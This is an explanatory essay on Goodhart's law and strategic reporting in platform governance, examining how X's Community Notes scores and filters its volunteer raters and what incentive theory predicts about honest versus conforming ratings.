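# Goodhart's law and strategic reporting in platform governance

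## What does it mean to judge people by their agreement with a group verdict?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to raise it. It matters in platform governance, which means setting and enforcing rules for what appears on a website or social network. Some platforms ask ordinary users to judge content and must decide which users to trust. The main example here is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X has no answer key for helpfulness, so it compares a volunteer's past ratings with the verdicts the raters eventually reached as a group. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this design consensus-based auditing. An audit here is a check on a person's past reports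 that decides their later standing, such as their influence, access or pay. A rater who knows how the audit works can do well by predicting the verdict, whatever they think of the note. This is strategic reporting, which means choosing a report for its consequences rather than because one believes it.

Take a rater who reads a note, finds it helpful, and expects a 70% chance that the group will reject it. Suppose the platform adds one point for a rating that matches the verdict and takes one away for a mismatch. (The real rules on Community Notes are more elaborate.) Marking the note helpful, which is what the rater thinks, wins a point with probability 0.3 and loses one with probability 0.7:

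0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Marking the note unhelpful swaps the two probabilities and earns +0.4 on average. Skipping the note earns 0. In general, if a rater thinks the group will share their view with probability p, an honest rating earns 2p − 1 on average and the opposite rating earns 1 − 2p. An honest rating therefore has a positive expected score only for people who expect to be in the majority.

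Most people don't care only about points. Suppose lying bothers this rater as much as losing c points would. Misreporting is then worth 0.4 − c, so the rater still misreports if c is below 0.4 and stays silent if c is above 0.4. A strong enough dislike of lying therefore leads to silence rather than an honest rating. To rate honestly, the rater would also have to value speaking up for its own sake at more than 0.4 points.

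Both responses distort the count. Suppose ten people read the note and four find it helpful. If two of the four rate it unhelpful instead, the count is two to eight. If those two don't rate it at all, the count is two to six. The share of helpful ratings falls from 40% to 20% or 25%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the note.

The rule also encourages people to rate easy notes rather than contested ones, where, as Alimohammadi and colleagues argue, independent opinions matter most. A rater earns an average of 0.9 points by going along with the likely verdict on a note whose outcome is 95% predictable, but an average of zero on a note that could equally go either way, however they rate it.

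### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He tells the story in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry reposted in 2018.

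In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observation. The version most people know came two decades later in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the inspection of British universities. Drawing on an essay by Keith Hoskin, Strathern wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

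Consensus-based auditing is a sensible idea to begin with because careful raters tend to match the group's verdict more often than careless ones. Suppose the group's verdict is right 90% of the time, a careful rater is right 80% of the time and a careless one 60%, and their mistakes are independent of the group's. The careful rater will match the verdict on 74% of notes and the careless one on 58%, so over a few hundred notes the platform could tell them apart without knowing the truth about any single note. Now suppose both raters find out that matching raises their standing, and both learn to predict the verdict 95% of the time. Each now matches on 95% of notes, so both scores have gone up but the platform can no longer use them to tell the raters apart.

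Goodhart links the law to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people change their behaviour when the authorities change the system of control. He adds, as the Lucas critique does not, that authorities who set a target like to show they have met it, and may hold back from intervening when they notice people manipulating the result. Platforms could easily do the same, since a rising rate of agreement among raters looks like success.

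Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed a similar law in the same decade. The more heavily decisions rest on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. A burglar caught in the act could bargain for a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some the burglar had probably not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate but made justice worse. The distortion matters a good deal for platforms because a volunteer's rating affects both the volunteer's own record and the verdict on the note, so a rating given to protect the record also damages the verdict.

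### Noise and gaming

People now use "Goodhart's law" for several different failures, only some of which involve anyone responding to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four. The simplest, which they call regressional, arises from noise alone. If a measure equals the thing you want plus random error, selecting the highest scores also tends to select scores inflated by error. If a thousand people each rate ten notes by flipping a coin, about eleven will match the verdict at least nine times. A platform that promotes everyone with at least nine matches will promote those eleven, even though none of them gamed the measure.

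In the extremal variant, a relation that holds for ordinary scores fails for very high ones. A rater with a perfect record, for example, may have rated nothing difficult. In the causal variant, the authority's intervention breaks the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a regulator who builds so many windmills that they alter the wind speeds the plan relied on. The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals, and Manheim and Garrabrant tie Campbell's law most closely to it.

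The term "cobra effect", from Manheim and Garrabrant, fits most raters better than "adversarial", which misleadingly suggests sabotage. It refers to the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras when British authorities offered a reward for dead ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the agent starts with its own goal, and the incentive adds the regulator's metric to it. Similarly, the rater with the 70% forecast began by wanting to rate notes well, and now also wants to match the group verdict because the platform gives points for it.

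Noise can make strict selection on a measure harmful even when nobody reacts to being measured. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show this with a model in which the measure is the goal plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, the measure loses its connection with the goal only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors are occasionally enormous, strict selection can backfire. At a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, they warn against picking anything narrower than the top 49%, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the model to errors that depend on the goal, and note that they too consider no malicious or adversarial player.

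More data would help the platform identify the lucky coin-flippers, because their agreement with the verdict falls back towards 50% over another hundred notes. But a rater who has learned to forecast the verdict will keep matching it at the same rate, so the extra notes will only make the platform more confident in them.

### Keynes's beauty contest

A group verdict is an unusual target because the raters trying to predict it also produce it through their reports. Goodhart's central banks, by contrast, targeted inflation, which no bank customer could change by guessing at it.

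Keynes gave the classic description of this situation in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, with the prize going to whoever comes closest to the average preference of all competitors. Picking the faces you like is a poor strategy, and so is picking the faces you think most people like, because most people are also playing to win. You end up guessing "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes believed that some people went several steps further.

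In the same chapter, Keynes describes a stock-market version of the rater's problem. It makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will price it at 20 in three months. The investor's honest estimate is still 30, but acting on it doesn't pay. Keynes thought concern for reputation had a similar effect, since people on boards and committees learn that it is better "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

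Keynes accepted that some investors ignore the game and buy what they think is good value, and he held that it makes a vast difference to a market whether such people predominate. The same is surely true of raters. Plenty of volunteers may never look at their score, and only data can settle how many. But raters are worse placed than investors to learn whether they were right. A company eventually makes a profit or fails to, which vindicates the patient investor who judged it correctly. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that a platform often has no outside truth about a note's helpfulness to check ratings against, so a dissenter who was right may never find out.

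### Why twelve raters might agree

Suppose twelve people mark the same note as helpful. Perhaps each opened the government table that the note cites and saw that the figure matched. This is agreement from shared evidence, which is what a platform's operators hope for, although all twelve will be wrong if the table is wrong.

Or perhaps three of them checked the table, and the other nine read an explanation by one of the three and found it convincing. Those nine believe what they report, but the platform has twelve ratings and only three inspections of the evidence.

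A third possibility is strategic conformity, in which some of the twelve think the note is poor but mark it helpful to protect their standing because they expect it to pass. Unlike ordinary herding, this doesn't require them to see anyone else's rating, because a reward for matching the verdict gives them a reason to conform to the one they expect.

Finally, the twelve may belong to a chat group whose organiser posted a link and told everyone how to vote. This kind of collusion can happen under any scoring rule, or without one.

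The dataset shows twelve identical ratings in every case, but it is hard to infer the cause of such a pattern. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) asked whether a researcher who observes only how people behave can infer that a group's average behaviour influences its members, which he called the reflection problem. The inference is impossible without prior information about who belongs to whose reference group, and may remain difficult even with it. A high rate of agreement on a platform is therefore very weak evidence of either conformity or quality.

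Changing the conditions under which people rate can help show why they agree. If the platform stops rewarding raters for matching the group verdict, strategic conformity should decline, while agreement based on shared evidence should remain. Hiding other people's comments until a rater has voted should reduce learning from others. Colluding accounts tend to rate many notes the same way, but so do people who share a political outlook, so even this pattern needs careful interpretation.

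### What independence is worth, and what honesty does not guarantee

The mathematical case for asking a crowd goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem applies to majority votes between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. If each voter is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But if ten of the eleven copy the first, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one person alone.

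Partial dependence is costly too. Suppose that n raters each report a number, that every report has the same error variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

and the first term does not shrink however many raters join. With r at only 0.2, a million raters cannot beat five independent ones.

Real voters are never fully independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds remain fallible but still do better than small groups. In a later review, *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that independence and competence are in tension. This could arise among raters because reading the same good source makes them better informed but also makes their errors more alike. So a platform shouldn't try to eliminate every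 influence of one rater on another. Strategic conformity is harmful because it reduces independence without making raters more competent.

Jury theorems also assume that one of the two options is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. That assumption fits well when the question is whether a statistic in a note is accurate. But whether the note is helpful may depend partly on the reader's values, and then it is less clear what the majority would be right about.

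Raters can report truthfully and still be wrong. In the model that Alimohammadi and colleagues use, each rater receives a private signal, an underlying value plus random error, and a truthful report passes on that signal, error included. Someone who rejects an accurate note because they remember last year's unemployment figure is mistaken but truthful. Another rater may also think the note is wrong but approve it because it looks popular, which makes the rating correct but untruthful. An audit by agreement will probably reward the second rater and penalise the first. Yet honest mistakes like the first rater's do little damage in a large group, because other people misremember other things and the errors partly cancel. Ratings that lean towards the expected verdict are all biased in the same direction, so adding more of them does not cancel the bias.

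## How does Community Notes decide which raters to trust, and why?

The verdict that Community Notes raters try to match comes from a statistical model that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Suppose a post claims that unemployment has doubled in a year, and a contributor (X's term for its volunteers) writes a note saying that the rate rose from 4.1% to 4.4%, with a link to the official figures. The note starts with the status Needs More Ratings, and only other contributors can see it. They rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X reruns its scoring algorithm as the ratings come in. If the note's status becomes Helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post. If it becomes Not Helpful, X collapses the note, and people have to click to read it. X normally stops rescoring the note after 14 days (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, *Hyperactive Minority Alter the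 Stability of Community Notes*, 2026).

Most notes never get a verdict. In June 2026, notes by human writers became Helpful 10.4% of the time and Not Helpful 9.0% of the time, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who all work on the programme. Those figures cover only notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, so the shares of all notes are lower still. Ten ratings is in effect the fewest a note needs to become Helpful. (AI systems have also proposed notes since September 2025, but human contributors' ratings still decide which ones X shows.)

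### Agreement across viewpoints

Twitter launched the programme in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, which used a much simpler rule. At first, a note needed a helpfulness score of only 0.5, meaning that half its raters approved of it. Poynter (2021) found a note with a score of 0.68 that cited a Time magazine article as evidence that a secret cabal had swayed the 2020 election for Joe Biden. On 17 February 2021, Twitter raised the threshold to 0.84, which would have excluded this note, but a large enough group of like-minded raters could still get a note over the new threshold on its own.

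Twitter's researchers later replaced the share with a model, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues set out in *Birdwatch* (2022). It predicts the rating r that a person u will give a note n, where 1 means Helpful, 0.5 Somewhat Helpful and 0 Not Helpful. In the notation of Alimohammadi and colleagues:

r = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u g_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to approve of notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, got a value of 0.17 when they ran the algorithm on all the ratings that X had published by June 2025. The term h_u is the individual rater's leniency, since some people approve of nearly everything. The rater factor f_u and the note factor g_n are positions on the main line of disagreement among raters. The model adds their product, so it predicts a higher rating when the two have the same sign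 and a lower one when their signs differ. The last term, i_n, is the approval that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint can explain, and X uses it to measure how helpful the note is.

The algorithm searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings at once, without data on who is on the left or the right. People who like the same contentious notes end up with similar factors. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes the result as a latent ideological dimension.

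The search also penalizes large values. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues published, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of μ, each h and each i, but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. The search therefore penalizes attributing approval to the note's quality five times as heavily as attributing it to a shared viewpoint.

This example uses three notes with a hundred ratings each. To keep the arithmetic simple, μ is 0.17, every rater has zero leniency, and each rater is at either +1 or −1 on the line of disagreement. X shows a note if its i_n is at least 0.40.

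| Note | Who rated it Helpful | Share Helpful | i_n | g_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 80 raters at +1, none of the 20 at −1 | 80% | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 35 of the 50 raters at +1, 35 of the 50 at −1 | 70% | 0.53 | 0 | Yes |
| C | All 100 raters, every one of them at +1 | 100% | 0.14 | 0.69 | No |

For note A, the model predicts 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.50 = 1 on one side and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.50 = 0 on the other, which fits the ratings perfectly. Note A fails even though four-fifths of its raters liked it, while note B passes with a smaller majority because the same share of raters on each side liked it. Note C's raters all liked it, but they were all on the same side. Its i_n and g_n must add up to about 0.83, and any split of that total fits the ratings equally well. The penalty determines the split, assigning five-sixths of the total to g_n, the viewpoint term.

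The thresholds have shifted a little. In October 2022 Wojcik and colleagues put the threshold for Helpful at 0.40 and for Not Helpful at −0.08. Alimohammadi and colleagues, who worked mainly from the code of 31 December 2022, put the lower threshold at −0.05. By June 2025, according to Truong and colleagues, a Helpful note also needed a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, which rules out notes that lean heavily to one side. X has also added special cases. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the programme's documentation, describes a rule from 28 February 2025 for notes that both sides dislike. A note becomes Not Helpful if it has at least three raters on each side, its average rating from each side is 0.4 or less, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less. A note that averages 0.35 on one side and 0.2 on the other would meet both rating limits.

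Some evidence suggests that this is a better target than a supermajority. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users from outside the programme, showing some of them posts with notes and others the posts alone. People who saw notes picked by the new kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22% for notes picked by the 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the model's notes more helpful, by about 10 percentage points. However, the survey covered only 38 notes, and when the researchers tested the chosen algorithm in April 2022, the reduction was 26%.

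The target also changes what a strategic rater has to predict. A note that splits the two camps usually stays at Needs More Ratings, and neither of X's audits counts ratings on notes that never get a verdict. So a partisan who honestly likes their own side's notes usually isn't penalised as long as the other side dislikes them. This makes the audits much gentler than ones based on a simple majority. They penalise people who dissent from a verdict that has support on both sides. Some of these people are careless or malicious, but one might be a statistician who has spotted an error that everyone else missed.

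### Rating Impact and permission to write

X keeps several scores on each contributor. One of them, Rating Impact, determines who can write notes. Twitter announced in September 2022 that new contributors would start at zero and could write notes once they reached five. According to the programme's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, the score rises when someone rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later reaches. The score falls when the rating contradicts that status.

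Suppose each match adds one point and each mismatch takes one away. A newcomer who matches the verdict 90% of the time would need about six counted ratings on average to reach five points. At 70% they would need twelve or thirteen, and at 60% they would need 25 (5 divided by 2p − 1, where p is the chance of a match). Only about one in five human-written notes with enough ratings gets a verdict, so a newcomer who picked among those notes at random might have to rate about 30 at 90% accuracy and 130 at 60%. They can reach five points faster by choosing notes that look likely to get a verdict and guessing what it will be.

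Once people can write notes, a separate score called Writing Impact rises when their notes become Helpful and falls when they become Not Helpful. Alimohammadi and colleagues report that writers lose the ability to submit notes if at least three of their last five were Not Helpful. Birdwatch's *Challenges*, a page from the programme's 2022 guide, explains that they must go back to rating other people's notes successfully to regain it. Community Notes also considers the author's Writing Impact when it picks which proposed notes to show raters. Since a note needs ratings to become Helpful, writers who have already succeeded get a better chance of succeeding again.

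### The rater helpfulness score

How much a person's ratings count depends on their rater helpfulness score, which X uses as a filter between two rounds of scoring. Rating Impact has no direct effect. In the first round, X fits the model to the ratings of everyone who has rated at least ten notes, and gives each note a provisional status. It then scores each rater's record, drops the ratings of people whose scores are too low, and fits the model again to the remaining ratings to produce each note's final status.

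Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula as

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of a person's valid ratings (defined below) and s is the number of those that matched the note's status. The letter h counts the times the person marked a note as helpful when raters had broadly agreed that it was harassing or abusive. The score must be at least 0.66 for the person's ratings to enter the second round.

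A rater with 20 valid ratings, 14 of them matches, scores 0.70 and passes the cutoff. With 13 matches the score is 0.65, and X drops all of their ratings, including those on notes unrelated to the mismatches. Approving of abuse once subtracts 10 from the number of matches, so the rater with 14 matches would score (14 − 10)/20 = 0.20. Even a rater who had matched every verdict would need 30 valid ratings to stay above the cutoff after one such penalty.

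Raters who write notes must also have an average i_n of at least 0.05 across their notes, and at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. Wojcik and colleagues found that the filters removed roughly half of all raters and half of all ratings from the pilot data. This shows that the filters affected many ordinary participants as well as a fringe of vandals.

A rater can do well on Rating Impact but fail on rater helpfulness. Suppose a prolific rater's valid ratings match the verdict 60 times and miss it 40 times. If each match adds one point and each mismatch subtracts one, their Rating Impact is 20, four times what they need to write notes. But their rater helpfulness score is only 0.60, so X ignores their ratings in the second round. The two measures therefore create conflicting incentives for someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the verdict will match their honest opinion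 of a note. Rating the note would raise their Rating Impact on average, but it would also tend to pull their helpfulness score below the cutoff.

### Valid ratings

X counts only valid ratings towards the rater helpfulness score, to stop raters from looking up notes that already have a verdict and rating them to match. A valid rating must come within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes all the ratings after that. It must also come before the note first becomes Helpful or Not Helpful, and the note must end up with one of those two statuses. For notes written before 18 May 2022, only the first five ratings count, because a note needed five ratings before it could have a verdict.

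If a note switches from Helpful to Not Helpful, or the reverse, every rating made before the latest switch becomes valid. A rating that copied the original verdict then counts against the rater.

These rules make copying pointless, but they don't stop raters from forecasting how a note will fare. A rater who opens a new note can see its wording, its source and the post it responds to. They may have learned that notes linking to official statistics tend to pass and that notes arguing with someone's opinion tend to fail, and they could do well by applying those patterns without opening a link. The text does seem to carry some information about a note's chances, since X offers AI note writers a model that uses a draft's text to predict whether raters will like it. A note's presence on the list of notes awaiting ratings may also be a hint, because X chooses which notes to list partly by their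 current scores.

A rater who tries to predict a note's final status doesn't have to predict far ahead. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that notes that became Helpful between January 2021 and January 2025 took 26 hours on average to do so. A rater who guesses correctly on the first evening has submitted a valid rating, which can match the note's status by the next day.

### When the rules changed

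The rater helpfulness score and Rating Impact both reward agreement with the verdict on a note, but the helpfulness score appears to be older. Wojcik and colleagues describe an early version of it in which only the first five ratings on a note were valid, a rule Twitter later relaxed. The documentation dates that change to 18 May 2022, so the score must have existed in some form by then, about four months before Rating Impact.

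From September 2022, Twitter applied the Rating Impact requirement for writing notes only to new contributors. It renamed the programme Community Notes in November and extended the requirement to all contributors on 21 December. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022), which quotes Twitter's post about the extension in full, reports that people who had joined before September could still write notes if they already had a Rating Impact of 5 or a Writing Impact of at least 1.

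A volunteer who joined in early 2022 had reason to match verdicts well before September, because their influence already depended on it. They did not need to earn permission to write until late December, and may never have needed to if they had already written successful notes. Anyone who compares ratings from before and after the autumn of 2022 to see whether people conformed has to account for the incentive starting at different times for different volunteers.

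Both audits still seem to be in force in 2026, although the evidence for their exact thresholds, 5 and 0.66, is older, and X could have changed them since. X still promises to show a note only if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. The documentation of March 2025 describes a filter on raters between two rounds of scoring, and Truong and colleagues found the two-thirds requirement in the code that X published on 27 June 2025. Nudo and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe a programme in which newcomers begin as raters and may write notes only after their behaviour has proved reliable.

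X no longer applies the filter everywhere. It now runs several versions of the model on different slices of the data. The main one, Core, covers countries where the programme is well established, and it uses the filter. Others cover particular topics, and X leaves the filter out of these because it "tends to remove too many ratings" for the model to produce confident results. A contributor whose ratings don't count in Core may therefore still influence notes on those topics.

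### Does Meta do the same?

Meta started Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, and Truong and colleagues report that it adopted the same core algorithm as X. Meta has published much less than X about how it treats raters. Its *Community Notes* page, last updated on 9 September 2026, says that a note appears only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, and that a simple majority is not enough. A contributor's ratings begin to count after they have submitted ten.

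The page describes no score for matching the outcome, no cutoff like 0.66, and no requirement to rate successfully before writing notes. Meta does notify contributors when a note they rated as helpful is published. That may encourage some people to rate notes as helpful because they expect them to be published, but a notification is a far weaker incentive than the risk of losing influence.

Meta may have such an audit, but its contributors have no way to know. ISD-US's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) points out that Meta and TikTok have not published their algorithms, so Meta could be running X's filter, a different one or none at all. Outsiders can see what X's filter does because, according to Community Notes' public repository, X exports its code there whenever it updates the scorer and publishes the ratings every day. A hidden audit would be harder to game,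 at least until people worked it out, but it would also be harder for anyone to notice if it was silencing honest dissenters.

In the same comments, ISD-US recommends that platforms reward good contributors with achievement systems and tiers that bring tangible benefits, because volunteers rarely see much result from their work. The recommendation is reasonable, but if the platform promoted raters for agreeing with the outcome, they would have another reason to predict it.

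### The case for auditing raters

The Birdwatch guide gives two main reasons for Community Notes to check its raters. The first is coordinated manipulation, which the guide predicts for any open rating system. The second is the burden of poor contributions, both from spammers and from well-meaning newcomers still learning what makes a note useful. Requiring people to rate before they write gives them practice, and ignoring new accounts until they have a record makes flooding the system slower and more expensive. Because X has no independent set of correct ratings, it has to build that record from the group's own verdicts.

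X also reports that the audit worked. When it extended the Rating Impact requirement in December 2022, it said the rule for newcomers had "increased average note quality so much" that everyone should now meet it. X had the best access to the data, and the claim is plausible, since people who have to rate other notes first will probably write better ones, and some of the worst writers will never qualify to write. But X's post gave no figures and did not define quality. If X meant the share of notes that became Helpful, the rule could have raised that share just by admitting people who were good at predicting what raters like. The share alone wouldn't show whether their notes were also more accurate.

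People do try to organise ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes users on the messaging app Telegram who worked together to push Helpful notes back to Needs More Ratings, so that the public would no longer see them. In a milder case, *Guide to Community Notes Rating*, by @BTScommnotes, tells fans of the Korean band BTS to rate notes as soon as they appear, share them so that others will rate them too, and recruit a diverse group of raters. The last instruction shows that @BTScommnotes understood the bridging algorithm rather well. The fans may all rate honestly, but if they rate because of the same appeal, their ratings are hardly independent.

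The audit is poorly suited to catching the Telegram tactic. Those users voted on notes that were already Helpful, so under the documented rules their ratings came too late to be valid. If the campaign succeeded, the note returned to Needs More Ratings, and ratings on notes with that status don't count towards the rater helpfulness score. A participant could therefore help hide a good note without lowering their score. They would need a decent score first, but they could earn it by rating uncontroversial notes normally.

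Another argument for monitoring raters is that a minority of them supply most of the ratings. Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, from the programme's launch to December 2025, and found that a fifth of the raters had supplied about four-fifths of the ratings. In the roughly 10% of ratings that concerned posts by accounts with a known party leaning, the most active tenth of raters were the most polarised, meaning that they tended to defend one party's accounts and target the other's.

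To find out how much the most active raters affect which notes are rated Helpful or Not Helpful, Nudo and colleagues deleted their ratings and reran X's own code. Without the top ten raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 Helpful notes (about 3%) lost that status, and 7,768 other notes lost their Not Helpful status. When they deleted the ratings of the top 10,000, less than 1% of all raters, the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes fell to 69%.

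Some of this happens because a note that barely had enough ratings will lose its verdict if a few of them disappear. A strongly partisan rater can also still be useful to a bridging algorithm, which needs people from both sides. But ten people who can affect thousands of public notes have great influence, and it is reasonable for X to ask how they have used it. The existing audit has not prevented this concentration. It checks how often a person's ratings match the verdict but does not limit how many ratings one person can contribute.

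### Is the existing filter enough?

Truong and colleagues used simulated data to test the filter against sabotage, because nobody knows which real notes are truly helpful or which real raters are acting in bad faith. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true level of helpfulness, and generated about 1.8 million ratings in a pattern that resembled the real data. Then they ran X's code from June 2025, including the filter, and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

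In one set of runs, bad raters each tried, without coordinating, to keep every helpful note from being shown. When they made up less than about 10% of raters, the filter caught most of them and the damage was limited. At about 12%, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

This happened because the filter compares raters' ratings with provisional statuses that the bad raters help to set. When there are few bad raters, the honest majority sets the statuses, and the bad raters' ratings repeatedly disagree with them, so the filter flags those raters. Once there are enough bad raters to change the statuses, which is when the platform most needs the filter, their ratings start to match and the filter no longer flags them.

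In another set of runs, the bad raters targeted notes on one side of the political line and rated everything else honestly. The algorithm began to suppress more of the targeted notes when about 5% of raters took part, and at about 20% it suppressed all the helpful ones. The publication rate for targeted notes fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes on the other side were published as usual. The share of bad raters needed to suppress at least 90% of the helpful targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side or the other.

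A rater who sabotages only certain notes could still meet a two-thirds cutoff. Suppose a fifth of their valid ratings are on targeted notes and they get every one of those wrong. If they match the verdict on 85% of the rest, their score is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, and their ratings still count. In practice they could match the verdict less often on the other notes, because a targeted note that stays at Needs More Ratings drops out of the calculation.

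The simulation supports checking raters in general, since it shows how much harm a determined minority could do and how well the filter deals with a small one, but it also shows that the existing filter is not enough. Saboteurs were not the only problem, because even with no bad raters, no polarisation and no preference for one's own side, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30–40% of the helpful notes.

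It is harder to say how likely such an attack would be. The June 2025 data included about 1.15 million raters, so recruiting 5% of them would require a conspiracy of nearly 58,000 people. But the simulated saboteurs were a random sample of raters, most of whom rate very little. If the effect depends on the saboteurs' share of the ratings, a campaign could achieve the same effect with about 14,000 people from the busiest fifth of real contributors. A campaign against notes on one obscure subject, which few other people rate, might need far fewer.

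## When does a reward for agreement favour an honest report?

Most of the theory concerns a simpler rule than X's, called output agreement, which rewards a person only when their report matches another person's. The best-known example is the ESP Game, in which two strangers looked at the same picture online, typed words to describe it, and scored when both had typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, report that the game collected labels for more than a hundred million images.

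The labels were useful, but players had a reason to choose obvious ones. Someone who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" in case their partner doesn't know the species. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) wrote a program that played the game without processing the images, using only the labels that earlier players had given. It still matched its human partner on 69% of images, and on 81% of those where the game had banned at least one word.

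### The condition for honesty with two signals

Suppose two raters look at the same note, and each comes away with one of two private signals, "good" or "poor". They each earn a point if their ratings match. A rater who saw "poor", and who expects the other rater (the peer) to be honest, will match by reporting "poor" if the peer also saw "poor", and by reporting "good" if the peer saw "good". Honesty is therefore the better choice only if

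P(peer saw "poor" | I saw "poor") > 1/2

and the same must hold for "good". Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, prove a version for any number of possible answers. Output agreement favours honesty if each person, having looked, thinks their own answer is the one a peer is most likely to have reached.

A reward for matching another rater's good-or-bad report favours honesty only if the rater thinks the other probably had the same experience. A rater's own experience is evidence of what others will experience, but it may be too weak to raise that probability above one half. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. Before trying the product, a buyer thinks there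 is a 35% chance that another buyer will have a bad experience. After having one, the buyer correctly raises this to 46%. But a reward of 1 for matching another buyer's honest report still pays 0.46 on average for admitting the bad experience and 0.54 for claiming a good one.

A slightly simpler case gives a useful rule of thumb. Suppose a share π of notes are good, and every rater's signal is right with probability q, whichever kind of note it is. After a "poor" signal, the odds that the note really is poor are

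(1 − π)q to π(1 − q)

and the first number is larger exactly when q is larger than π. Since peers are right more often than they are wrong, a peer has probably seen whatever is probably true. So reporting "poor" pays only if raters' judgement is more accurate than the base rate. If 80% of notes are good and raters are 75% accurate, each of them does best by approving everything. At 85% accuracy, honesty pays.

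Experts can fail to meet this condition too. *When Voters Like to be Right* (Midjord, Barraquer and Valasek, 2021) cites estimates for the committees that advise on new drugs in the United States. Members' private information is wrong up to 27.5% of the time on average, while the prior probability that a drug is good reaches 84% in some categories. The estimates come from a model with finer-grained signals, so they don't apply exactly here.

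People who know they hold a minority view fail the condition by definition. Some of them doubt themselves, like Miller and colleagues' eBay customer, who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent and still expects the next customer to be happy. But a statistician may be certain that a popular note misreads a table, and equally certain that most raters won't notice. Confidence doesn't help the statistician meet the condition, because the reward depends only on what the peer reports.

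### When everyone gives the same answer

Even where the condition holds, honest reporting is only one of several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If everyone else rates every note "good", someone who honestly reports "poor" matches nobody and earns nothing, so each person does best by also reporting "good". Rating everything "poor" is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both are called uninformative because the reports are the same whatever people saw.

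A reward for agreement can favour raters who always give the same answer over honest ones. Suppose half of notes are good and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two raters who always say "good" agree every time, and honest raters can match that only if their judgements never differ. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that even peer prediction, a family of more sophisticated reward rules, typically has an equilibrium with a higher reward than truth-telling.

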